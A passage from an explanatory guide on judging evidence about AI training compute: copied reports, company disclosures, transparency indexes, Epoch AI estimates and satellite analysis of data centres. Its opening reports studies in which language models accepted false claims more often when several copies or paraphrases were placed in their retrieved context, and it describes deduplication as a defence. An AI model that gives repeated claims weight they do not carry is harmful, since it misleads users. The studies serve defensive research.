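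The number of outlets also mattered. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%.

In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) found a similar weakness on real questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. He gave four models up to ten documents that opposed their initial answer, either distinct web texts or paraphrases of a single one. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model changed its answer 67.6% of the time with distinct documents and 76.5% of the time with paraphrases, and the other three models showed the same pattern. The largest model he tested changed its answer more often with distinct documents when there were only one or two, but more often with paraphrases as the number grew. Part of the gap may come from style, since GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, possibly more clearly than the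 average web page. Repetition had less effect when the models started with one document on each side.

Other experiments had similar results. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), some questions had two correct answers, one of them supported by a single document. The standard methods performed up to 8% worse when the other answer had three supporting documents instead of one. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), telling models to consider how credible each source was weakened the effect of repetition in several model families, but not enough to restore the models' original ranking of the sources.

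Repetition also makes answers too confident. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) covers more than 20,000 calls to an AI agent. A simple method combined the agent's reports into a range for the true value. With one report, the range contained the true value 94% of the time. With 32 reports based on the same underlying evidence, it did so only 26% of the time. The problem disappeared when the reports had independent origins.

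Most of the models in the first two experiments were small, and the Gemini models date from 2025, so newer ones may count sources better. For now, removing copies before the model reads them seems safer than warning it about them. Metales and colleagues tried this with claims they had inserted into 15,084 real articles. Showing phi4 only one report from each group of copies cut the share of reworded false claims it accepted from 67% to 14%, or to 34% when the rewriter had invented extra details. The share of true claims it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points. Grouping barely helped when two outlets had agreed on the same lie without copying each other.

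Even a detector that catches each copy 92% of the time will miss at least one of ten copies 57% of the time, if its misses are independent. A missed copy looks like a second source, so an article that doesn't match the other nine is weak evidence of a second root source until someone has traced it.

### Merging reports that were separate

The opposite mistake is to count two reports as one when they had separate root sources. A reader who does this with two independent Larkmoor reports will estimate a probability of 50% instead of 80%.

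A reader can measure how often a grouping rule wrongly merges independent reports by trying it on pairs of articles already known to be independent. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* used 250 pairs of articles, which two of its authors labelled without seeing the program's scores. They agreed that 100 pairs were independent reports of the same event, and the novelty test wrongly merged one of these. In the larger trial with inserted claims, the text and novelty tests together wrongly merged 12 of 1,038 independent groups, or 1.2%.

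Wrong merges mainly cause true claims to be missed. When Metales and colleagues raised the rate of wrong merges from 5% to 30% in a simulation, the share of true claims that phi4 accepted fell from 49% to 42%, while the share of copied false claims it accepted stayed the same.

The 1.2% rate comes from general news, where each reporter can find a different witness or quote a different official. The rate is probably higher for news about training runs. Two reporters with separate informants might each write a short article that mentions only Larkmoor, 20,000 H100 chips, Ohio and March. The second article would have a novelty of zero, so the test would wrongly classify it as a copy. Agreement on true facts is very weak evidence of copying (a ratio of 1.2).

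Comparing the texts of two reports sometimes can't show whether they are independent. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* proves that two identical reports can be either pure repetition or real corroboration, and that the two cases call for different conclusions. To tell them apart, the reader needs to know how each newsroom got its story.

### When "confirmed" earns partial weight

Newsrooms often write that they have "confirmed" another outlet's story. That can mean anything from obtaining a contract to calling the same spokesman. The formula for a single source's likelihood ratio can handle this uncertainty. Let *i* be the chance that the second newsroom had its own root source. A newsroom with its own source confirms the claim with probability *t* if it is true and *f* if it is false, and a newsroom without one repeats the claim either way. Then:

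ratio for the second report = (*i* × *t* + 1 − *i*) / (*i* × *f* + 1 − *i*)

The table uses *t* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.2, and starts from the 50% that the first Larkmoor report justified. The values of *i* are suggestions, and nobody has measured them.

| What the second article shows | *i* | Ratio | Probability after both reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| It credits the first outlet, or shows no reporting of its own | 0 | 1 | 50% |
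| Its reporter confirmed the claim with an unnamed person | 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% |
| The same, plus a new detail that proves correct | 0.8 | 2.3 | 70% |
| It identifies a different person or document with direct access to the facts | 1 | 4 | 80% |

When a second newsroom says it has "confirmed" a report, that carries partial weight if the newsroom did its own reporting but may have reached the same informant, and full weight only if its article shows that it got the facts from a separate source. If the second reporter is known to have called the first reporter's informant, the call mainly shows that the informant wasn't misquoted, and the claim still rests on one person.

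A corrected mistake is one of the best signs of separate reporting, because a copier would usually have repeated it. With the numbers from the shared-error table, one differing answer lowers the probability of copying from 50% to about 17%. The reader has to check that the new version is right, since careless copying also produces differences.

Dong and colleagues use a simpler discount. If a site has probability *P* of copying from another, its vote counts as 1 − *cP* of a full vote. With *c* = 0.8 and *P* = 0.4, that is 0.68. Their full model applies the discount to the logarithm of a source's weight, so a ratio of 4 would become 4<sup>0.68</sup>, or about 2.6. The formula above gives only 1.9 when *i* is 0.68. The discount works well for choosing quickly between rival answers, but it is too generous for judging how probable a claim is.

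## Company disclosures and the estimates built on them

The original source of a claim about a training run is often the company that did the training. The reader then has to ask why the company published the figure and what consequences it would have faced if the figure were false.

### What companies gain

A company that is raising money or recruiting researchers has a reason to make its computing power look large. Plans are the easiest to inflate, because nobody can check them when they are announced. In January 2024, Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips that year, which would have been about an eighth of all the Hoppers sold. Epoch AI notes that Meta never confirmed whether it had met the goal.

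Companies can also benefit from reporting low figures. Low figures advertise efficiency, as DeepSeek's $5.576 million did, and they can keep a model below a legal threshold or hide chips the company should not have. A company can often produce a low figure without lying, by counting only the final run or only pre-training.

Companies also describe their rivals. Epoch's figure for Anthropic is based on a leaked memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. In it, OpenAI put Anthropic's data centre capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of its own. OpenAI had an obvious interest in looking bigger than its competitor.

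Many companies prefer to publish nothing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores developers on what they disclose. In it, Google says it withholds FLOP counts because competitors could combine them with parameter counts, the architecture and a summary of the training data to work out its methods. This is plausible, because training takes roughly six FLOP per active parameter per token, so anyone who knows two of total FLOP, active parameters and training tokens can estimate the third. Anthropic was less specific, and gave the same sentence about protecting proprietary information for 27 of the index's 100 items. Copyright lawsuits give developers another reason not to describe their training data.

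If a company never publishes FLOP counts, it will omit them for huge and modest training runs alike, so a missing count is almost no evidence of a run's size (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). If a company used to publish counts and stops, that is slightly stronger evidence of an unusual run, but the company may just have changed its policy.

### What a false statement would cost

The threat of punishment makes a false statement less likely. Suppose a company publishes a certain figure 80% of the time when the figure is true. If the threat cuts the chance of publishing it when false from 20% to 2%, the likelihood ratio rises from 4 to 40. The table ranks company statements by the penalty for falsehood, from heaviest to lightest.

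| Statement | What a falsehood risks | Typical content about training |
|---|---|---|
| Audited filing or prospectus | Lawsuits from investors, action by securities regulators, and sometimes prosecution | Spending, leases and large customers |
| Report required by statute | Fines | Safety procedures and summaries of training data |
| Technical report | Embarrassment if other researchers find the error | Architecture, tokens, chip types and GPU-hours |
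| Interview | Contradiction by the interviewer or a competitor | Plans and round numbers |
| Social media post | Contradiction in the replies | Boasts and round numbers |

The ranking is only a rough guide, because securities law can also apply to an interview or a post that misleads investors. Auditors also check a company's accounts but not every statement published with them.

Statements that carry the heaviest penalties for being false also tend to be the vaguest, because lawyers take out whatever they don't have to include. Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026 mentions "one AI research and deployment company" that contributed "a meaningful amount" of revenue by renting Nvidia's chips from cloud companies. Epoch AI takes this to be OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. Companies often use 10% of revenue as the threshold for disclosing a large customer, but Nvidia's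 wording doesn't show whether OpenAI reached it. The statement is almost certainly true, but it gives no idea of how many chips OpenAI used. A technical report might give an exact number, but its publisher would face much less legal risk if the number were wrong.

### What two prospectuses revealed

The Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Hong Kong law makes directors liable for untrue statements in a prospectus, so their prospectuses are better evidence than most of what AI companies publish.

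Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the listing documents of MiniMax and Z.ai to find what each company had spent on compute for research and development. MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. Denain and Wu estimated that the final training runs of released models accounted for 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% in an earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024. Most of the rest presumably paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

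The total spending in this calculation comes from documents for which the companies are legally liable, but the cost of the final runs is an estimate. For most models, Denain and Wu took a FLOP count from Epoch's model database, converted it into chip-hours and multiplied by a rental price. They assumed that chips achieve 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training and cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The highest resulting estimate for a run is almost five times the lowest. For reinforcement learning, the assumed range is 5% to 20% of peak speed in the article's main text but 1% to 10% in its appendix.

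MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, about the same as Z.ai's. That weakens the suggestion that MiniMax could spend more of its budget on final runs because it was copying ideas others had already tested. Denain and Wu call the evidence for this suggestion inconclusive. They also note that 12.2% is too low, because they removed Hailuo's training cost but not its research cost.

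Z.ai's spending total includes fees to outside compute providers but not the cost of the hardware it owns, so its real spending was higher and the share that went to final runs was lower. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the money.

The main finding holds up fairly well despite these problems. For final runs to make up half of the spending, MiniMax's would have to cost more than twice the estimate, and Z.ai's four times. A developer's research budget therefore may not have gone mostly into the models it released. Denain and Wu hoped in March 2026 that stock market listings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would soon make the same calculation possible for larger developers.

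### What AI laws make public

AI-specific laws require developers to report more regularly than a stock market listing does, but most of the information that would help identify a training run goes only to officials.

| Law | Developers publish | Developers give to officials |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A summary of the training data | Training compute, training time and energy use, on request, and a notice when a model passes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
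| California's SB 53 | A transparency report for each new frontier model, and a safety framework from the largest developers | Serious safety incidents, and the largest developers' assessments of risks from using models internally |

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, with penalties from 2 August 2026. Wan and colleagues judge that the Act requires little public disclosure from these developers. A voluntary code of practice encourages signatories to consider publishing more of what they document, but at the end of 2025 DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta had not signed it.

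The Act also requires the European Commission to publish a list of models that pose "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Appearing on the list would be good evidence of a large training run, though not proof, because the Commission can also designate models on other grounds. Some models will be close to the threshold. By the rule of thumb, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training took about 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so whether the model exceeds the threshold could depend on the compute used in post-training.

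California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A transparency report under SB 53 is a hint that a model passed this threshold, but a cautious developer might also publish one for a smaller model. The law does not require developers to publish the FLOP count, the number of chips or the training location. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027.

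### How voluntary disclosure has changed

Because the law requires so little disclosure, outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored these disclosures since 2023. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025.

For the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues wrote 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four cover the resources used to build a model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its use after release. They contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to submit reports. The team compiled reports on six others from public documents. Two people independently scored each company on every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to their reports. These changes raised the average score by almost 10 points, so the index partly measures how much effort a company put into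 replying.

Nine of the indicators concern compute:

- the compute used in the final training run
- the total compute, including research and development
- the length of the final run
- the type and number of chips
- the compute provider
- energy use
- carbon emissions
- water use
- how the developer divided its compute among its teams

On average, companies satisfied 26% of these nine criteria. IBM and Writer, which both sell AI to businesses, satisfied all nine, and DeepSeek satisfied four. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney satisfied none. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used in their final training runs. The companies behind the models with the highest estimated compute were among the least open about their compute use.

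The 17-point fall overstates how much individual companies changed. Nine companies appear in both editions, and their average published score fell by only five or six points, to about 49. The four companies that Wan and colleagues scored for the first time, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5. About two-thirds of the fall therefore comes from scoring a different set of companies.

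Even the smaller fall depends heavily on Mistral, which lost 37 points, partly because its flagship model in 2025 no longer had public weights. The other eight companies lost only one or two points on average, because gains of 31 points at IBM and 16 at Writer offset most of the losses elsewhere.

Stricter criteria explain part of the fall, but how much is unclear. Fifty-five of the 2025 indicators were new, 36 were reworked versions of old ones, and only nine stayed the same. For example, a company could previously earn a point with a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. The tougher rules may also have lowered the newcomers' scores. Separating the two effects would require scoring the 2024 disclosures under the 2025 rules.

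The share of companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% to 30%, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, which hosts the index. Companies often disclose new information in these reports, so a company that declines to submit one gets a lower score even if it has withdrawn nothing it had already published.

Some companies also clearly stopped disclosing certain details, regardless of how they were scored. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 and named nobody in 2025. AI21 Labs gave a training compute figure of 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 2024 and none a year later. Meta disclosed in 2024 that it had used 16,000 A100 chips. For Llama 4, the model the 2025 edition scored, it gave the chip type and the total GPU-hours, but not the number of chips. The compute indicators also changed less than most of the others.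 Disclosure about compute therefore probably did fall at several large developers, although the headline figure is a poor measure of how much.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from the university's AI institute, found that the largest reported parameter counts had stayed near 1 trillion for three years. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had stopped reporting the size of their largest models, so the plateau mostly reflects which companies still report. Elsewhere, the survey puts xAI's Grok 4 at 3 trillion parameters.

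### From 1.9 gigawatts to a share of the world

OpenAI scored zero on compute in the December 2025 index. A month later, its chief financial officer published compute figures that are now among the most widely used in the field. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, gave the power capacity of the company's computing as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. These figures cover everything OpenAI does, including inference, so they can't be used as the size of a particular training run. They also show rapid growth, which a chief financial officer has an incentive to publicise. OpenAI's chart marked the 2025 value with an "E", for estimate, but people who repeat the figure usually leave that out.

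Epoch AI converted the 1.9 gigawatts into H100-equivalents (H100e) in several steps.

1. It decided what the figure meant. Power capacity can refer to the computing equipment alone or to the whole site, including cooling. Epoch gave the first meaning a 90% chance, partly because the second would give a surprisingly low result of just over a million H100e.
2. It allowed for rounding and for errors in OpenAI's figures. This gave 1,950 megawatts for the computing equipment, with a 90% interval from 1,441 to 2,291.
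3. It estimated which chips used the power. Epoch assumed that each year OpenAI added Nvidia chips in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them, after a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters.
4. It converted the power into chips. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. The newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s.

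The result was 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

A megawatt can power about 690 H100s, or enough GB200s to equal about 1,210 H100s (1,210 H100e). OpenAI's 1,900 megawatts would therefore have given 1.3 million H100e if it had used only H100s, and 2.3 million if it had used only GB200s. OpenAI did not disclose its mix of chips, so converting megawatts to H100e contributes a large part of the uncertainty.

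The first step also makes the estimate slightly circular. Doubting an interpretation because it leads to an implausible result is reasonable, but it lets Epoch's prior idea of a plausible result influence the estimate. The estimate is therefore weaker confirmation of that idea than it looks.

To turn the estimate into a share of the world's compute, an analyst also needs a world total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) starts with about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, then subtracts chips that were probably not yet running.

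| Delay between sale and use | World total | OpenAI's share, at 1.74 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 million | 8.7% |
| One quarter | 16 million | 10.9% |
| Two quarters | 12 million | 14.5% |

Epoch estimated OpenAI's share of the world total at 10% to 15%. That range widens to about 8% to 18% after allowing for the uncertainty in OpenAI's total. The two totals are also not independent, because Epoch used Nvidia's sales for both the world total and OpenAI's mix of chips.

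Other websites soon repeated the result. ClawdBytes' *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute yet* (2026) credits Epoch but describes all 20 million H100e as operational, while keeping the share of 10% to 15%. These figures are inconsistent, since its 1.7 million H100e for OpenAI would be only 8.5% of 20 million. The mistake is easy to make because Epoch's article opens by giving 20 million H100e as the world's computing power and explains only later that some of the chips were not yet running.

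Silicon Forward's *The Compute Oligopoly* says that OpenAI "operated" around 1.7 million H100-equivalent GPUs, backed by 1.9 gigawatts, and that its compute tripled in a year. OpenAI's power capacity tripled, but Epoch estimates that its compute more than quadrupled, because the newer chips do more computation per watt. Silicon Forward also gives a world total of 16 million, after "a typical one-quarter deployment lag". Epoch chose that lag as a reference case, so the Silicon Forward and Epoch pages almost certainly have a common origin.

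In September 2026, Epoch AI repeated the 1.7 million figure when it launched its data on chip users. A reader might find the number on two Epoch pages, from May and September, and on two other websites, but all four pages depend on the same disclosure by OpenAI.

### One database behind many charts

Epoch's database of AI models has a similar role in statistics on training. Stanford HAI used a copy from 12 February 2026 for its charts of notable models and their parameter counts, training data and compute. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* uses a file downloaded from the same database to chart how training compute is divided between the United States, China and the rest of the world. If both sources show the United States ahead, the second is not independent confirmation of the first, because both use Epoch's data. Stanford's use of the data is some evidence that it is good,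 but Stanford had no extra access to the training runs.

Estimates of the world's AI compute can be even more misleading, because different numbers can come from the same source. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported more than 15 million H100e in January, the AI Index gives 17.1 million, and Epoch gave 20 million in May. All three are versions of one Epoch estimate from different dates, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. The AI Index figure also seems to include an unfinished quarter. In its chart, the total grows by 31% in the third quarter of 2025 and by only 3% in the fourth.

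According to the AI Index, companies have stopped reporting parameter counts, but training compute "can be estimated independently". A footnote describes how Epoch does this. Epoch multiplies the speed of the chips by how long and how heavily the developer used them, or calculates the number of operations from the model's architecture and training data. If neither is possible, Epoch can infer compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known.

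These estimates don't require a company to publish its FLOP count, but they need other disclosures, such as the number of chips or tokens. The benchmark method depends on other developers' disclosures, and its reference models will get older as fewer companies report their compute. It also can't test whether more compute leads to better scores, because it assumes that relationship. Epoch AI says its *AI Chip Users* (2026), which covers whole companies instead of single models, relies on company disclosures, media reports and analysts, with "some guesswork involved".

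Missing data can also distort a chart even when every number in it is correct. Poleg includes only models with a compute estimate, and says so. A large model whose compute nobody can estimate is therefore left out of its country's total.

### Removing one disclosure

A reader can find out how much a conclusion depends on one disclosure by taking it away.

1. List the figures that the conclusion uses and trace each to its root source.
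2. Remove one disclosure and everything calculated from it.
3. Recalculate with what remains, or widen the range if nothing can replace it.
4. Put the disclosure back and repeat with the next one.

OpenAI's power figures make a good test case because Epoch AI has a second model that doesn't use them. That model takes press reports that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, and estimates how many chips the money could rent at the prices of the time. Epoch prefers the model based on power figures because the spending model requires more assumptions.

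| Conclusion | With OpenAI's power figures | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 | 1.74 million H100e | 1.64 million H100e |
| OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024 | 384,000 H100e | 506,000 H100e |
| Growth during 2025 | 4.5 times | 3.2 times |
| Share of a world total of 16 million | 10.9% | 10.3% |
| Share of the world's compute that five large technology companies own | 71% | 71% |

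Without the power figures, the estimates of OpenAI's size and share at the end of 2025 barely change, though the range for its size widens to between 1.14 million and 2.41 million. Leaving them out does weaken Epoch's conclusion that OpenAI grew faster than the industry. Epoch estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI's estimated growth is well above that when the power figures are included, but only 3.2-fold without them, a difference too small to mean much with error ranges this wide.

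The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* and covers Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. It does not change because it is based on chip sales and ownership. But it relies on Nvidia's regular disclosures that its largest customers provide about half of its data centre revenue. Without those disclosures, Epoch AI still has analysts' estimates, which put four of the five companies at about 48%, but the analysts may have used Nvidia's disclosures too.

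The estimate for Anthropic is weaker, because Epoch's median of 1.19 million H100e relies mainly on OpenAI's memo. One alternative is to use cloud spending. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic's cloud spending in 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, and 42% of OpenAI's compute would be about 730,000 H100e. That is probably too low, because Anthropic used cheaper chips and may have grown mostly late in the year. Evidence from the sites Amazon built for Anthropic suggests 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, and Anthropic also rented other chips. Without the memo, Anthropic still probably had less compute than OpenAI, and it is plausible but uncertain that it had more than a million H100e.

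The test can also show that a little-noticed statement matters more than a famous one. In May 2026, Epoch AI concluded that the five best-resourced developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute. It attributed 20% to 30% to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined, and about 15% to the AI labs inside Google and Meta. The 15% depends partly on Google's statement that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and if its lab used nearly all of that, the five developers' total would be 50% to 60%. This is unlikely because Google rents chips to customers, but without the statement, the conclusion would depend on a guess about how many. Removing OpenAI's 1.9-gigawatt figure would hardly affect the conclusion.

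If a disclosure passes the test, the conclusion would be much the same without it, but the disclosure could still be false. Even the agreement between two methods can mislead, because an analyst who already knows the answer from one may choose assumptions for the other that produce the same answer. The test should also remove all figures from the same company together. The press reports of OpenAI's spending may have come from people or documents inside OpenAI. Without those reports and the power figures, a reader would have little basis for estimating OpenAI's compute except Nvidia's sentence about an unnamed customer.

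## Evidence from sites, permits and power, and what its absence shows

A large training run needs a building, electricity and a way to get rid of heat. Anyone can photograph the equipment for these from above, so outsiders can count the fans around a data centre without relying on the company, whereas OpenAI's 1.9-gigawatt figure originally comes from OpenAI. Analysts usually combine such counts with permits and company statements, so a reader still has to work out which parts of an estimate come from the photograph.

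### From a photograph to a number of chips

Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI data centres. Its *Methodology* explains how its researchers find a site, study it and calculate its capacity.

They mostly hear of sites through announcements, news, other databases and social media. The New York Times, for example, led them to Amazon's data centres in Mississippi. They knew only that some were in Madison County, so they searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings there by their resemblance to an Amazon data centre in Indiana. Sometimes the search for one site turns up others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio, they came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

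Modern AI data centres have three features that together set them apart from warehouses and factories:

- cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, usually rectangular units with fans on top
- backup generators, usually diesel, which look like a row of plain boxes beside the building
- a substation, which in the United States looks like a grey slab covered in electrical equipment, and in China often has a building of its own

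Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels 10 metres across, which is enough to show when land was cleared and roofs went up. Counting fans takes commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. Even a sharp image may not show where a site's electricity will come from. In an August 2025 image of xAI's Colossus 2, SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers, which showed that xAI was preparing to cool about 200 megawatts, but could find no substation or turbines.

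Permits fill some of the gaps. Diesel backup generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air quality permit, which gives the number of generators and their capacity. Backup capacity often matches the site's peak demand, although at the largest sites it increasingly falls well short. Applications may also contain blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. The applicant supplies this information, but a false statement in a permit application carries more legal risk than one in a press release.

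Photographs can correct both permits and press releases. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, xAI had permission for 15 gas turbines at its first Colossus site, but photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 by April 2025. The same study covers a data centre that Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The study comes from someone who had also worked on Epoch's database, so its favourable view of satellite imagery is not an outside assessment of Epoch's method.

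Epoch AI turns the equipment into an estimate of computing capacity with a chain of formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

number of chips = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

IT power is the power the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for the heat from lights and power supplies, which the cooling system also has to remove. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to its IT power. Epoch assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others unless it has better information. The last two overheads cover the processors, memory and networking around each AI chip.

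Suppose an image of a Larkmoor data centre shows 60 chillers, the model gives each a cooling capacity of 2 megawatts, and the cooling overhead is 1.2. The IT power is then 60 × 2 / 1.2, or 100 megawatts, and the whole site needs about 140 megawatts. 100 megawatts can run about 69,000 H100s, or enough GB200s to equal 121,000 H100s, according to the power figures in Epoch's estimate for OpenAI.

The image can't show which of these chips Larkmoor bought. Epoch usually infers the type from its data on which companies own which chips, assuming that chips go into use a quarter after they are sold. For example, it assumes that a Google site that opened in early 2026 has a mix of two recent generations of TPU. Inferring the type matters as much as counting the fans. Epoch's figures work out to about 1,240 H100e per megawatt for a Texas site with new Nvidia chips, 2.6 times the figure of about 480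 for a Chinese site with Huawei chips.

### Testing the cooling model

Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, allows a check on the first step. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and its model gave them a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document puts the flow of cooling water at 144,480 gallons a minute. By industry convention, every 3 gallons a minute count as one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts:

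144,480 / 3 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 megawatts

The two figures differ by less than 1%. They are largely independent, since one comes from the size of the towers' fans and the other from the flow of water. The match is good evidence that the model can measure towers of this type. It doesn't show how much of the capacity Google uses, or for what.

Epoch has found a true cooling capacity for only one other site, where its model was also almost exactly right. For further sites, it compared the model's estimates with reference values, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. The estimates were between 77% and 118% of those values. But Epoch had tuned the model partly on these reference data, after larger errors at first. A model usually fits the data used to tune it better than new data, so this range probably makes the model look somewhat too accurate. Epoch also estimates that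 80% of its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that would mean an 80% chance that the true figure is between 71 and 140 megawatts.

The largest error Epoch describes came from misidentifying equipment. Its model for cooling towers produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. Counting the fans more accurately would not have helped, and a second analyst who also took them for cooling towers would have confirmed the wrong answer. Epoch noticed the mistake because the estimate was so far off, and a misidentification that added 30% would have been much harder to spot.

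Some data centres have no visible cooling equipment for the model to count. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. A new campus in the Chinese city of Ulanqab has no central chillers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*.

### Six estimates for Abilene

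The data centre that the company Crusoe built for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, is one of the best-documented AI sites. Epoch AI has six estimates of the total power of each building at the site, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and chose 147 as the most trustworthy and consistent. Some estimates come from direct reports of power capacity, and others from the cooling and chip models.

The six figures are within 37% of each other, but how reassuring that is depends on which of them would have changed if Crusoe had overstated the size of the site. The table sorts the public evidence about Abilene on that basis.

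| Evidence | Root source | Would it change if Crusoe had exaggerated? |
|---|---|---|
| Power capacity in Crusoe's 2024 impact report | Crusoe | Yes |
| Number of chips, multiplied by the power each one needs | Crusoe for the number, Nvidia for the power | Yes |
| Gas turbines in permit documents | Probably Crusoe or a contractor, as applicant | Possibly, but at some legal risk |
| Cooling units in images | The images, with Epoch's model | No |
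| Substations in images | The images | No |

Crusoe disclosed that each building would hold 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. At about 2,090 watts per chip, that gives 104.5 megawatts of IT power per building. Multiplying by the standard PUE of 1.4 gives 146 megawatts, almost exactly the 147 megawatts Epoch chose. Epoch may have reached its figure another way, but it adds little to what Crusoe had already disclosed.

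The estimate of the site's computing capacity seems to depend on Crusoe even more. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) gives 1.019 million H100e for the site. Eight buildings with 50,000 chips each, at 2.53 H100e per chip, come to 1.012 million. A reader who sees the satellite image beside the 1.019 million figure could easily assume that somebody calculated the figure from the image.

The turbines' capacity is a poor guide to the size of a building because the site also draws on the Texas grid. The data firm Cleanview found an initial 360 megawatts of turbines in permit documents, less than a third of the 1.2 gigawatts that eight buildings would need.

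So the six estimates probably come from two or three separate sources: Crusoe, the images and perhaps the permits. The cooling count is less precise than a chip count, but it is the most valuable check because Crusoe could not have changed it by reporting a different number. But Epoch may have included Abilene among the sites it used to tune the cooling model, which would make the agreement weaker evidence.

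### What Epoch saw at Horinger

Huawei's campus in Horinger, part of the city of Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, is harder to study because fewer documents are public. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the campus has 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of IT power, and will have 141,000 H100e in early 2028. The table separates the observations behind these figures from the announcements and assumptions.

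| Part of the estimate | Seen in images | Announced or reported | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building 1 | Fans turning in June 2025, and water vapour in March 2026 | | In operation since June 2025 |
| Buildings 4 and 5 | Fans turning in May and August 2026, and cars outside Building 4 | | In operation |
| Building 2 | Structure complete in June 2026 | A completion filing in late September, according to the local government | Three more months to install servers |
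| Building 6 | Under construction in August 2026 | Room for 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips | All will be the 950DT version, and the building will open in February 2028 |
| Chips in use | | | Ascend 910C and 910B, judging mainly by which chips were available |
| Share of racks in use | | About 76% across the Horinger New Area | The same share for Huawei |
| Later expansion | | Up to 50 buildings, in one unconfirmed report | Left out of the estimate |

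Satellite images can reveal that the fans were turning because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving blade leaves coloured traces that a stationary one doesn't. Turning fans show that the cooling system was on and that something inside was probably producing heat, but not how many racks held AI chips.

To estimate how many of Huawei's racks are full, Epoch uses the 76% figure, which covers the whole district. The district has 62 data-centre projects at various stages, including sites for China Mobile and two large banks, according to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería a los* (2026). Huawei may fill its racks faster or more slowly than a bank does. If every rack in the three working buildings were full, the estimate would rise from 81,000 H100e to about 107,000. If half were full, it would fall to 53,000.

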